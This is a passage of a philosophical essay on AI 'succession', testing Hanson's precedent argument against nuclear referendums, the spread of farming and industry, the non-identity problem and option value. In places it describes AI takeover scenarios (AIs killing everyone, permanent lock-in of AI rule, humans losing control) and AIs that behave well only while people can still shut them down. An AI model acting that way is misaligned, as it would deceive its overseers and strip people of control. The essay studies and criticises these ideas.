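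European voters come closer to what Hanson describes. Austria had already built a nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf when it held a referendum on 5 November 1978. Just 50.5 percent voted against the plant, according to House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, but it never supplied any power. Even this vote was partly about other things. The opposition People's Party had withdrawn its support for the plant the year before, and the Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no.

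Sweden's 1980 referendum is even harder to interpret. Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980* lists three options, all of which meant giving up nuclear power. Two would have let the plants run to the end of their working lives, and they won 18.9 and 39.1 percent. The third would have stopped construction and closed all the plants by 1990, and it won 38.7 percent. Voters couldn't choose to keep nuclear power permanently, so the result can't show how many wanted to. According to the Deutsches Museum, the government's winning proposal was to continue for the time being and phase the plants out in the distant future. Denmark's parliament decided against nuclear power in 1985 without a referendum.

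Italian voters gave the clearest refusals. They voted against nuclear power in 1987, in the aftermath of the Chernobyl disaster (Hardenberg, *Nuclear Power, No Thanks!*, 2011), and Italy then shut its remaining plants. When Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to bring nuclear power back, it lost another referendum. Physics Today's *Italy votes no to nuclear power* (2011) reports turnout of about 57 percent, with some 95 percent of voters against the government.

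The dates don't fit Hanson's explanation very well. Sweden voted a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Italy voted a year after Chernobyl and again three months after Fukushima. These voters may have overreacted, but they were reacting to evidence from reactor failures they had watched on the news, not to an unusually clear view of the distant future.

The harm done by the refusals is uncertain but probably not small. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting accidents, and both Austria and Denmark went on to burn a lot of coal. France is the comparison that best supports Hanson's argument. Its government launched a huge reactor programme in 1974 without a vote, even in parliament, and France has had some of the cleanest electricity in Europe ever since. However, the countries that refused avoided the risk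 of a domestic accident and the problem of storing the waste, and no one can say exactly what they would have built or how safely they would have run it.

Even so, progress did not stop. AI Impacts thinks that nuclear regulation probably slowed American growth over the following 45 years, but calls the result hardly catastrophic, because other industries kept growing and inventing. The same publics that turned against reactors took up personal computers and mobile phones within a generation, and some later changed their minds about reactors. Sweden's parliament voted in 2010 to allow new reactors to replace old ones. Swiss voters imposed a ten-year ban on new plants in 1990 and declined to extend it in 2003. When a public can reconsider, its mistaken refusal of one technology does little to threaten progress in general.

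In his later post *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson makes the argument without relying on imaginary votes. He says that opponents have often blocked big changes in some region for a time, and that this has on average gone badly for the region. He accepts that each change probably risks huge losses. But he wants concrete reasons to think a particular change is unusually bad before he will resist it, and he does not find most of the reasons people give about AI convincing.

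This is a sensible rule for ordinary innovations, but the track record can mislead. If people sometimes stop a change because it is dangerous, the changes that went ahead will look safer than the full set of proposals was. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, made a related point in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. He agreed that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, but said that some were right, and that governments treat nuclear weapons very differently from the internet. The historical record also can't include a change that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to write it down. Any historian will find that humanity has survived every change so far, whether the danger was small or humanity was lucky.

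### A conqueror's grandchildren

Even if Hanson is right that people would have voted against industrialization, and nearly everyone today is glad it happened, a defender of the precedent argument still has to show that it was therefore permissible. That inference fails in other cases, where nobody is tempted to make it.

A king's army conquers a valley of 10,000 people, kills 6,000 of them and rules the rest. The king brings in settlers, builds roads and sets up honest courts. Sixty years later 9,000 people live in the valley, most of them descended from soldiers and settlers. Nine in ten say they are glad the conquest happened, and the king's grandchildren conclude from this that he did nothing wrong.

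The survey left out the people who were killed. If we count them as 6,000 votes against, approval falls from 90 percent to 54. If the valley's population then doubles and people's opinions stay the same, approval rises to about 68 percent, although the killing is the same. The king could bring it close to 90 percent again by waiting for enough births. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by those who came through it. Surveys about industrialization have a milder form of the same fault, because they can't include the handloom weavers or the children who died in the mill towns. Surveys about agriculture can't include the early farmers whose health suffered.

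Even a fair count would not help the king much, because a massacre doesn't become permissible when a majority who gained from it approve. But the grandchildren may be decent people who hate violence, so it is worth asking why they are so pleased.

One reason is that without the conquest they would not exist. Their grandmother came to the valley as a settler and met their grandfather there. Each person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm, so if a couple had conceived even a month later, they would have had a different child. Any event large enough to change where people live, whom they marry or when they have children therefore changes who is born, and after a few generations nearly everyone is someone who would not otherwise have existed. This leads to a puzzle developed by the philosopher Derek Parfit, known as the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's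 *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates it with environmental policy. A reckless policy may leave future people with worse lives than a responsible one would, but the responsible policy would have produced different people. So the reckless policy seems to be worse for nobody, as long as the people who live under it have lives worth living. If an act can only be bad by being bad for someone, it is hard to say what was wrong with the reckless policy.

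Hardly anyone alive today would exist without the Industrial Revolution, so hardly anyone can complain that it made them worse off. A successionist might hope to use this point, which is fair about us, but it doesn't apply to the weavers, who already existed when the power looms came and were worse off afterwards. The 6,000 people in the valley were also alive when the army arrived. The same reasoning also weakens the case for gratitude. If we would not have existed without industrialization, then it did not make us better off than we would otherwise have been, at least in the ordinary sense.

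It also makes approval a poor guide to what people should have chosen. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman shows why in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009). She discusses a fourteen-year-old girl who is wondering whether to have a baby now. The girl knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it. She would be right to be glad, but she should still wait until she is older. If she waits, she will have a different child, love that one, and be glad she waited. Since she will be glad either way, she can't decide what to do based on her future gladness.

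Harman then traces the appeal of such reasoning to the principle that if you reasonably expect to prefer something later, and will be in no worse a position to judge then than you are now, you should prefer it already. A similar principle may well hold for beliefs, because the truth doesn't change and a better-informed later self is a kind of expert on it. But preferences reasonably depend on whom we love, and we come to love new people. The mother's love for her child gives her a reason to be glad she had the child, a reason she lacked as a girl. Similarly, we love people, cities and music that industrialization made possible, and nobody in 1800 could have loved them.

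Being glad about a choice later is sometimes good evidence that it was the right one. In Harman's example, she finishes a paper instead of going to the cinema, and she will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice. A defender of industrialization can likewise point to longer lives and fewer child deaths, which would be improvements no matter who was born to enjoy them. These results are strong reasons to think industrialization did good, and people's later approval adds little to them. But benefits to later people don't show that Parliament treated the croppers justly.

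It is harder to say what the king's grandchildren should feel. R. Jay Wallace, a philosopher at Berkeley, wrote a book on this question, *The View from Here*. His summary, *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), defines regret in its purest form as a preference that something had gone otherwise, and affirmation as a preference that it had not. We affirm the people we love, and Wallace thinks this commits us to affirming whatever was historically necessary for them to exist. He calls this process the affirmation dynamic. The grandchildren love their own children, who would not exist without the conquest, so they can't wholeheartedly wish that it had never happened.

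Wallace denies that this justifies anything. A decision that was wrong when it was made stays wrong, even if nobody can now regret it. Thomas Nagel's review of Wallace's *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books gives an example. A friend promises to drive you to the airport and doesn't turn up. You miss your flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. You can hardly regret that your friend broke his promise, but he still should have kept it.

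Critics doubt that our attachments commit us to affirming events so far in the past. Wallace accepts that, for all we know, they commit us to affirming some of the worst atrocities in history. Nagel finds this extravagant and suggests that affirmation has something like a statute of limitations, so that we can take most of the past as given and limit our approval and regret to what follows from it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The View from Here* says Wallace does surprisingly little to defend the affirmation dynamic. Neither Wallace's view nor Nagel's supports the precedent argument. If Wallace is right, we have to affirm the factories but can still call what happened to the croppers wrong. If Nagel is right, a person can be glad to be alive in 2026 without approving of the factories, so there is much less retrospective approval than the argument assumes.

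Of the philosophers, Bernard Williams seems to offer the king the most support. In 1976 he imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children in a grim situation and goes to Tahiti to paint. The painter can't know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams held that only success could justify the choice. Gauguin would have a basis for thinking he was justified if he became a great painter, but not if he became a bad one. This seems to permit doing something terrible and judging it by the results.

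Williams's example of Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint, supports a much weaker conclusion than that consent was unnecessary. Gauguin's success lets him justify his choice to himself. But it does not oblige his family to forgive him, as Lang explains in *Gauguin's lucky escape* (2018), and Williams says they can go on complaining. Williams also gives a better comparison for anyone who gambles with other people's lives. A trustee may not bet a child's money on a risky venture, even if the child would get all the winnings, and the objection remains if the bet succeeds.

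Many philosophers think Williams conceded too much even to Gauguin. We ordinarily judge a decision by what the person had reason to believe when making it, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* defends against Williams. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody is lucky, but his decision to drive was still unreasonable. By that standard, the king has to defend his conquest with what he knew before the battle. He knew his army would kill thousands, and he could only hope that the roads and courts would follow.

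The descendants of the 4,000 survivors also would not exist without the conquest, so it is not obvious that it harmed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* covers the dispute over what we owe to the descendants of people who suffered past injustices. Parfit's problem plays a large part in that dispute. Perhaps the king's heirs owe the survivors' descendants the land that their grandparents would have left them, or perhaps only equal treatment from now on. Either way, the king's grandchildren can say without contradiction that they are glad to be alive, that they don't want to undo the last sixty years, and that their grandfather was a murderer.

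### Who could approve of succession?

Later generations of humans could at least look back and judge farming and factories. If AI replaces humanity, who can look back and judge that change will depend on the form the replacement takes.

If AI systems killed everyone, only the AIs would be left to approve. If humanity died out because people had too few children, the last people might approve, but they would be judging the change before it was complete. If humanity survived but lost control to AI, there would be people to ask, possibly billions, and their approval would deserve some weight if they were healthy and free to speak. But the same AI systems would probably control much of what those people read, watched and learned at school. Harman mentions a drug that leads someone to make terrible choices while making her happy with them and glad that she took it. Her later gladness is no evidence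 that she chose well, and foreseeing it gives her no reason to take the drug. People under the permanent control of AI could be in a similar position without being able to find out.

People who slowly merged with AI would be the best witnesses, because those who remembered ordinary human life could compare it with their new life from experience. But they could speak only for those who merged. In the version that the biologist at the New York gathering described, only a select group makes the transition, so most of the affected population would have no one to speak for them.

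In Nagel's account, Wallace thinks that Gauguin should feel deeply torn about leaving, because the family he wronged still exist and still have a claim on him. The young mother need not feel torn, because the person with a complaint against her is her daughter, who is glad to be alive. The daughter's complaint fades because she is happy with her life. Killing someone does not remove their complaint in this way, so there could still be cause to regret succession even if it left no humans to complain. Wallace is also talking about what people should feel afterwards, and he thinks that the young mother's decision was wrong whatever she feels.

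Suppose that a thousand years from now the AIs are thriving, and they all sincerely say that it was right for them to replace us. Some successionists might treat that judgment as settling whether the replacement was right.

The weight of that verdict depends on whether the AIs could have reached a different one. Suppose someone starts out thinking that succession is equally likely to turn out well or badly. If the makers trained their systems to approve of it, so that the AIs would express approval in 99 percent of the good outcomes and 99 percent of the bad ones, their approval should leave the odds even. If the AIs were free to judge, and would approve in 90 percent of the good outcomes but only 30 percent of the bad ones, their approval would raise the odds of a good outcome to three to one. So it matters who chose the AIs' values, and for what purpose. If a company builds an AI to be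 content with its place in the world, the AI's contentment doesn't show that the company acted well.

The successionist has a serious reply, which is that every generation's values come from its predecessors. No child chooses her first language, and most grow up with something close to their parents' religion and politics. Parents, schools and governments shape children's opinions on purpose, and often teach them to be proud of their country's past. If such influence disqualified a judgment, nobody's approval of anything in history would count, including our own approval of the Industrial Revolution. In *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson argues that AIs are our descendants. He says we make them in our image by distilling the behaviour and ideals in our texts, so they inherit our cultural values, including some respect for ancestors. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes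 his earlier comparison of worries about AI to worries about giving the young too much freedom to question inherited traditions. On this view, people who dismiss an AI's approval because humans shaped it hold it to a standard no human meets.

The reply is right that a judgment can count even though someone else shaped the judge. Human approval carries weight because upbringing is such a poor means of control. Parents compete with friends, books, rivals and the child's own temperament, and they can't go back and adjust a child who reaches a conclusion they dislike. Many descendants of slaveholders condemned slavery, and the grandchildren of Victorian mill owners mostly thought that small children should not work in mills. Because people can and do condemn their ancestors, their approval is informative when they give it. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model's opinions before release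 and retrain it if the answers are unwelcome.

Developers' control over AI systems is far from perfect, and the systems often behave in ways their makers did not want. A successionist could fairly say that this makes AIs more like children. It would make their approval of succession more independent, and so better evidence. But it would also weaken Hanson's assurance that AIs will inherit our values, because an AI that can disagree with its makers about succession can also disagree with them about whether to keep people alive. Approval from an AI that had kept human values and also judged freely would be strong evidence, but nobody can know before succession that they have built such an AI.

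Like the king's grandchildren, even the impressive witness would owe its existence to the change it was judging, and it would not be one of the people whose agreement was in question. Its approval might show that the future was going well for AIs, and perhaps that the universe contained more happiness than before, but the witness could not forgive anyone on behalf of the people AIs had replaced.

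### How much agreement a change needs

Later approval may not excuse a change, but requiring everybody's agreement to every large change would stop almost everything, as Hanson and Townhall warn. A more moderate position is that the need for consent rises with how much people stand to lose and how hard a mistake would be to correct.

Most people already apply something like the principle that a change needs more consent the more it affects people. A council may repaint a bench without asking anyone, but it should consult the public before it closes a road. Destroying a village requires much more consent, which authorities have not always obtained. In 1965 Liverpool flooded the Welsh village of Capel Celyn to make a reservoir, under an Act of Parliament that no Welsh MP had voted for. The city needed the water and went on using it, but its council apologized in 2005.

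The moderate position explains why the early precedents trouble us so little. A family that sowed some wild wheat risked part of one season's food and could stop the next year. Thousands of these small decisions eventually remade the world, but on this view the need for consent depends on the losses people could have foreseen and the corrections they could still make. Someone who launched a website in 1993 needed nobody's permission for similar reasons. The croppers could see that they would lose their living, so by this standard they had a strong claim to be heard. Nuclear power lies in between. A meltdown can leave a district uninhabitable for decades, which is a good reason to let people vote on a plant, but if they refuse one by mistake, they can still build it later.

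Hanson could object that refusing also has victims. If AI would soon cure a disease, some patients will die during any delay, and they can't correct the mistake either. Anyone who uses the moderate position does have to count those deaths. They are a reason to ask for consent quickly, and to allow medical research while people debate the rest, since curing cancer doesn't require replacing humanity with machines. Hanson also warns that a body able to enforce a global pause would be frighteningly powerful, and that such bodies tend to block things permanently. That is a real danger of one way of enforcing a refusal, but it doesn't show that the people affected have no right to refuse.

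Another difficulty is who decides how high the stakes are. Developers who assess their own project will be inclined to conclude that it needs little consent, as the landowners did with enclosure. The assessment therefore has to come from people who don't profit from the answer, and they will sometimes be too cautious.

For the most serious changes, even a vote may not be enough. A majority can approve a tax or a power station for everyone, because those who lose the vote stay alive and can campaign to reverse it. But ninety-nine villagers can't consent to the death of the hundredth, however much their grandchildren would benefit.

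## Is AI succession irreversible in a way that earlier changes were not?

If changes that are harder to correct need more consent, critics of the precedent argument can argue that AI succession needs more than farming or factories did. People could correct what went wrong with farming and factories, they can say, but nobody could correct AI succession. Defenders can answer that nobody has ever undone farming either. Both claims can be true, because people can correct the harms of a change without undoing it.

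Restoration means going back to the way things were before, while revision means changing a new way of life without going back to the old one. Suppose a couple sell their house and regret it a year later, after the buyer has demolished it. They can't restore what they had, but they can still revise their new situation by repainting the new house, extending it or moving again.

### Why people could not go back to foraging

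At first, people could abandon farming. Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, explain that early farming often produced fewer calories than foraging for the same effort, so foraging was the better choice where people were few. As an area filled up, each extra forager found less to eat, while an extra farmer could clear another plot and do about as well as the previous one, as long as there was spare land. At some population density it became worth growing a little food alongside foraging, and if the population fell again, people could stop.

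They lost that option because farming fed more people. Most of what grows in the wild is inedible to humans, so foragers need a lot of land, while a farmer fills a field with plants people can eat. Settled families could have more children than families who kept moving, and the children could work in the fields. The larger population needed more food and found better ways to grow it, which fed still more people. Once an area held more people than its wild food could support, they could not all go back to foraging without some starving. Lenton and Scheffer call this a ratchet effect.

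The growth of the world's population shows how hard it has become to return to earlier ways of life. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), there were about 4 million people 12,000 years ago, about 1 billion around 1800, and about 8 billion today. Until 1700 the average growth rate was 0.04 percent a year. At that rate a population takes about 1,700 years to double, so hardly anyone could have noticed that going back was becoming impossible.

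Nobody knows exactly how many people could live by foraging. *Reconstructing the biogeography of a hunter-gatherer planet using machine-learning* models a world populated entirely by hunter-gatherers like those ethnographers have studied. A web page called *How Many Hunter Gatherer Can Earth Support* gives the result as about 6.1 million people, and lists other estimates of about 10 million and 17 million. These figures are shaky, since *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* puts the maximum for ancient Australia and New Guinea alone at 6.3 to 6.5 million, more than the lowest estimate for the whole world. But even if the true number were ten times the highest global estimate, foraging could feed only about 2 percent of the people now alive.

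The world probably passed the point of no return early. At the average growth rate, the population would have grown from 4 million to 17 million in about 3,600 years, before the first lasting states formed and long before anyone could have held a vote. Industrialization can't be reversed either, since roughly half of humanity eats food grown with factory-made nitrogen fertilizer. Giving up the internet would be extremely expensive but perhaps not impossible, since some governments have shut it down for weeks at a time and many people remember life without it.

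A critic who objects to AI succession only because nobody could restore the old world must also object to farming for the same reason. Defenders of the precedent argument are right that succession is no different from farming in this respect.

### What people could still change

People who could not leave farming still changed a great deal about it by taking up new crops, abolishing serfdom and redistributing land. The Factory Acts and later reforms also changed industry. Lenton and Scheffer give two examples of how suddenly such changes can come. The transatlantic slave trade flourished for centuries, but countries abandoned it within a few decades, despite the powerful economic interests behind it. Foot-binding in China lasted for about a thousand years and then ended within one generation. Campaigners had typically spent a long time apparently getting nowhere before changes like these,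 so a practice can look permanent when it isn't.

The defender can reply that this power of revision was never worth much to most people. A serf could not abolish serfdom, and foot-binding broke girls' feet for ten centuries before it ended. Industry has also had effects that nobody can undo, such as the extinction of species and the carbon dioxide that will keep the climate warm for thousands of years. These examples do show that the earlier changes were less correctable than critics sometimes suggest. But even where most individuals were powerless, some humans could always change how their society worked, and over time they extended that power to many others.

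Irreversibility matters for consent because being able to revise a change later can partly make up for not having been asked about it. If a council closes a road without consulting residents, they can still vote the councillors out and get the road reopened. If nobody will be able to revise a change, people can only have their say before it happens.

Whether and when people would lose the power to change course depends on the form succession takes. If AI systems killed everyone, people would lose it at once. If humanity died out because people had too few children, they would keep it until near the end, since even a few thousand healthy young adults could probably rebuild the population. If people merged with machines, they might never lose it. They might be unable to get their old bodies back after replacing most of them with machinery, but if they still governed themselves, they would be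 in much the same position as farmers who could not return to foraging.

Loss of control is harder to assess because it is permanent by definition. If people could take power back from AI systems, the episode would not count as succession. Calling this form of succession irreversible is therefore true but uninformative. A more useful question is whether people who handed power to AI could later take it back.

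### Could AI make its own rule permanent?

Many regimes have tried to last forever, but all have failed or changed. Dictators die, and their heirs want different things. Soldiers refuse to fire on crowds, workers go on strike, and foreign armies invade. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. "Lock-in" is their term for fixing in place some feature of the world, such as a set of values or an institution, for a very long time.

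Their argument starts with memory. A ruler's wishes become distorted as they pass from one generation to the next, but a computer can copy a file exactly and repair damage to it. Suppose it keeps three copies of a record and, once a year, corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point in a given year, the chance that two of them have an error there in the same year is about three in a trillion. More copies would make the chance even smaller.

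Copying a text exactly doesn't settle what its words mean, though. The US Constitution has guaranteed "equal protection of the laws" since 1868, but the Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and ruled against it in public schools in 1954. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that an institution run by AI could store whole minds as well as documents. When a new kind of case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of an original mind and ask what it thought. It could also compare its working AIs with their stored originals and replace any that had drifted.

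Such an institution would not have to fear aging leaders or disobedient soldiers and workers, because AIs would do all of those jobs. If it were also much stronger than any rival, it could prevent outsiders from overthrowing it. The report concludes that such institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. *What is lock-in?*, which compares several definitions, gives Riedel's simpler version, in which values become locked in if a single AI system makes the world's highest-level decisions and its values never change.

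This argument is about what would be technically possible, not what is likely. It requires someone to build AIs with stable values, which developers can't yet do reliably, and one institution, or a group that acts as one, to become dominant. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, treats lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that he had been criticized for it on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias.

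But doubts about lock-in help the precedent argument less than they seem to. If rival AI systems kept competing, the world would keep changing, but people might have no part in changing it. Human rulers sometimes gave their subjects rights because they needed taxes and recruits to fight their rivals. AI systems with their own factories and weapons would need neither, so people would have little to bargain with. And if AIs killed everyone, that would be irreversible even if the AIs themselves stopped working a year later.

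Lock-in also doesn't require succession. A human dictator could use obedient AI to make his rule permanent, leaving everyone else unable to change course. Anyone who objects to succession because it is irreversible should object to that too.

### When is an irreversible change a catastrophe?

An irreversible change can be good, as the eradication of smallpox was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk therefore requires more than permanence. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is such an outcome.

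Bostrom contrasts such catastrophes with terrible events from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade. He adds that these could still be the end for many individuals and for persecuted groups.

His definition refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. Greaves (2023) says in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that AI replacing our species therefore need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors had what she thinks makes humans special: intelligence and a high capacity for well-being. Even AIs that felt nothing might avoid a catastrophe by creating large numbers of other beings with good lives.

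Greaves's point helps successionists because it implies that irreversibility alone does not make succession an existential catastrophe; it also matters what the successors would be like. But Greaves is asking how good the future would be overall, which leaves open whether the people replaced were wronged.

Greaves also points out that it is hard to know at the time whether a change is permanent. If a totalitarian regime took over the world with the help of AI, people living soon afterwards could not be sure that it would never fall. Similarly, people would have to decide whether to hand power to AI without knowing whether they could take it back, or whether they would want to.

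### Why it can pay to wait

Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) consider what to do with a piece of wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it later. If the owner leaves it alone, they can still build a dam later if people turn out to want one, but if they develop it now, they can't restore the wilderness. Leaving it alone therefore has extra value, because the owner can use what people learn in the meantime. This is often called option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from a related idea. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

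Suppose, for example, that a future in which people stay in charge is worth 0, and that replacing them with AI would be good (+100) with probability 0.8 and bad (−100) with probability 0.2. Going ahead now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 on average, which looks much better than the 0 from doing nothing.

Now suppose that waiting would reveal whether replacement would be good or bad, but would also shrink the gain by 5 percent. People would then go ahead and get 95 if replacement would be good, or call it off and get 0 if it would be bad. Even a successionist who is 80 percent sure that replacement would be good should wait, because waiting is worth 0.8 × 95 = 76.

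The advantage of waiting disappears if people can undo a bad result with little loss. If they would lose only 5 in total, including the harm done before they reversed it, acting now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 5 = 79. That is slightly better than waiting, because trying the thing out is then the way to learn about it that loses the least. Someone who launched a website in 1993 was in roughly this position.

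| Choice | Result if replacement is good | Result if it is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | +100 | −100 | 60 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | +95 | 0 | 76 |
| Act now, and undo a bad result for 5 | +100 | −5 | 79 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act anyway | +95 | −100 | 56 |

The argument for waiting doesn't require people to be especially cautious, because a loss of 100 counts exactly as much as a gain of 100 in these averages. But it does require them to learn something while they wait. If they learn nothing and go ahead anyway, they have only made the gain smaller. In this example, waiting is worthwhile if it would expose more than a fifth of the bad cases, provided it never raised a false alarm about a good one.

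Waiting may not teach us even that much about AI. Researchers might find out more about whether AI systems are conscious, which Faggella's torch depends on, but there is no agreed test and there may never be one. They might also learn how to check a system's values. But some AIs might behave well only while people can still shut them down, and nobody can fully test how they would behave afterwards without giving up that power. Waiting could, however, teach us whether people agree to be replaced, which we can't learn in a laboratory.

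Waiting can also be dangerous. If the delay carries a chance p of a disaster as bad as a bad replacement, waiting is worth 76 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, or 76 − 176p. This falls below 60 when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent, and acting now is then worth more even though nobody could undo it. If the extra danger were half a percent a year, people could wait about nineteen years before the risk outweighed the value of what they might learn.

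These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that people know the odds and that whoever decides to wait can make everyone else wait too. A company that pauses while its competitors carry on may get the drawbacks of delay without the benefits. The example also puts everything on one scale. A successionist could score a universe full of happy machines at +100 even if the machines had killed everyone to get there, and the arithmetic would be the same. So option value can give successionists a reason to wait, by their own standards, but it can't show that replacing people afterward would be permissible.

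### Could the successors bring humans back?

A successionist might say that even extinction could be reversible. Advanced AI systems could keep human DNA, along with our books, films and medical records, and create new humans if they ever saw a reason to. Nothing in physics obviously rules this out.

If AIs brought back the human species, the new humans would be different individuals from those who had died, just as the settlers in the conquered valley were different people from the villagers the army killed. AIs would have to raise the first of them, who would know human culture only through what the AIs had kept and chosen to teach.

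More importantly, the AIs would decide whether to bring humans back. The people affected by farming and factories could change things themselves, but humans recreated by AIs would start with no such power. The objection is stronger if humanity died out voluntarily. The last generation might leave frozen embryos with instructions for using them, and might have good reason to trust the machines to follow those instructions. That would be a kind of revision arranged in advance, though nobody could change the instructions afterwards.

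### Refusing AI can close off futures too

Refusing advanced AI also causes irreversible losses. Patients die while they wait for cures, and a pandemic that a superintelligent system could have stopped might destroy humanity. By Bostrom's definition, a permanent ban on advanced AI could even count as an existential catastrophe, if intelligent life needed AI to achieve most of its potential. The OECD points out that benefits and costs can both be irreversible, so a decision should take into account the permanent effects on both sides.

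People can usually reconsider a refusal to build a technology, as Sweden did with nuclear reactors, and by the time they reconsider superintelligence, they will probably know more about how to build it safely. The exception would be a ban that a world government could enforce forever, perhaps by using AI. Critics of succession have as much reason as Hanson to fear such a ban, because it too would leave people unable to reverse the decision.

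People can also refuse one kind of AI and keep others. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build other things instead. If specialized AI tools could find most of the cures and detect most of the pandemics, the danger of waiting would be a much weaker argument for succession. Nobody knows how much such tools could do without becoming general systems. But a successionist who relies on the 9 percent figure must count only the risk that replacing humanity would remove and these tools would not.

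### Every choice closes off some futures

The most sweeping reply is that everything people do is irreversible. Once farmers had filled Europe, nobody could find out what European foragers would have done with another ten thousand years. Even small acts have permanent effects. Greaves imagines a case in which helping somebody cross the road changes who is later born and, a century later, leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. If people needed everyone's consent to close off possible futures, they could not even help someone cross a road.

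This refutes the idea that irreversibility alone creates a need for consent. But Greaves also explains why the road example is no reason for worry. Nobody could have predicted the takeover, and refusing to help was just as likely to cause one. With succession, people can foresee which futures they would lose. Killing everyone or permanently handing over control would rule out every future in which people decide how to live, whatever else happened. The first farmers ruled out many possible futures but left some of that kind open.

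A successionist can answer that AIs would have more futures open to them than we do. They might settle other planets, live for millions of years and think of things that no human brain could. If so, succession would leave intelligent life with more options but people with none. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose options matter. Suppose a company takes over a family's farm without asking and has the money to build a hospital, a factory or a town there. The land now has far more possible uses, but the family can no longer choose any of them.

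## Does it matter that everyone would be affected, and quickly?

People who can't revise a change afterwards need to learn as much as they can beforehand. They often learn by watching others go first, but that takes time and requires that some people not yet be affected. Critics of the precedent argument can say that AI succession would affect everyone quickly, so nobody could learn this way. Comparing how far and how fast earlier changes spread helps show whether they were different.

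### How far and how fast the earlier changes spread

Farming began when the world had very few people. Historical estimates collected by the U.S. Census Bureau range from 1 to 10 million people in 10,000 BC, and from 813 million to 1.125 billion in 1800. A later Bureau table gives about 5.7 billion for 1995, and the Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July 2026.

Farming also spread very slowly. In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza took radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites in Europe and compared each site's age with its distance from the Near East, where European farming came from. More distant sites tended to be younger, which implied that farming spread at an average of about 1 km a year. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) repeated the analysis with 735 sites and found a speed of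 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. Farming spread towards South Asia at a similar speed, about 0.65 km a year, according to *The Near-Eastern Roots of the Neolithic in South Asia* (Gangal, Sarson and Shukurov, 2014).

At 1 km a year, farming takes 3,000 years, or 120 generations of 25 years, to spread 3,000 km. It advances 25 km in a generation, about a day's walk. These are averages, and the spread included long pauses. According to Pinhasi and colleagues, farming took almost a thousand years to get from Cyprus to Crete. The averages also don't describe what happened in any one valley, where a band of foragers might have found farmers clearing the woods within a few years.

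Industrialization started in a country with about 1 percent of the world's people, and much of the world still had few factories a century later. The internet spread much faster. About 15 percent of the world's population used it in 2005, a quarter in 2009 and half in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026). ITU (2026), the UN's agency for digital technologies, puts the latest figure at an estimated 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent.

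AI products have spread faster still. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI said that 800 million people used it every week, about a tenth of humanity. It could spread faster because its users already had phones and internet connections. But widespread use of AI is different from AI replacing humanity. A billion people could ask chatbots for recipes without giving up any control over the future, and if AI systems did take control, people who had never used a chatbot would lose as much as those who had.

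| Change | People alive | Share affected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 1–10 million (10,000 BC) | A few regions at first, nearly everyone eventually | Over 3,000 years to cross Europe |
| Industrialization | 0.8–1.1 billion (1800) | About 1 percent lived in Britain, where it began | Over two centuries, and still incomplete |
| Internet | 5.7 billion (1995) | 76 percent use it in 2026 | About three decades |
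| AI succession | 8.2 billion (2026) | Everyone, in most forms | Unknown |

How quickly AI would replace humanity depends on the form succession takes. AI systems that set out to kill everyone might do it in days. If people died out because they stopped having children, it would take at least a human lifetime, because the last children would have to grow old. Losing control to AI or merging with it could take years or generations.

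### Do numbers change the need for consent?

A company that wants to test a drug on the people of an island needs each islander's agreement, whether the island has a thousand inhabitants or eight million. Testing the drug on eight million people without asking would do more harm in total than testing it on a thousand, but it would wrong each person in the same way. So if an act needs consent when it affects eight billion people, it probably also needs consent when it affects only a village.

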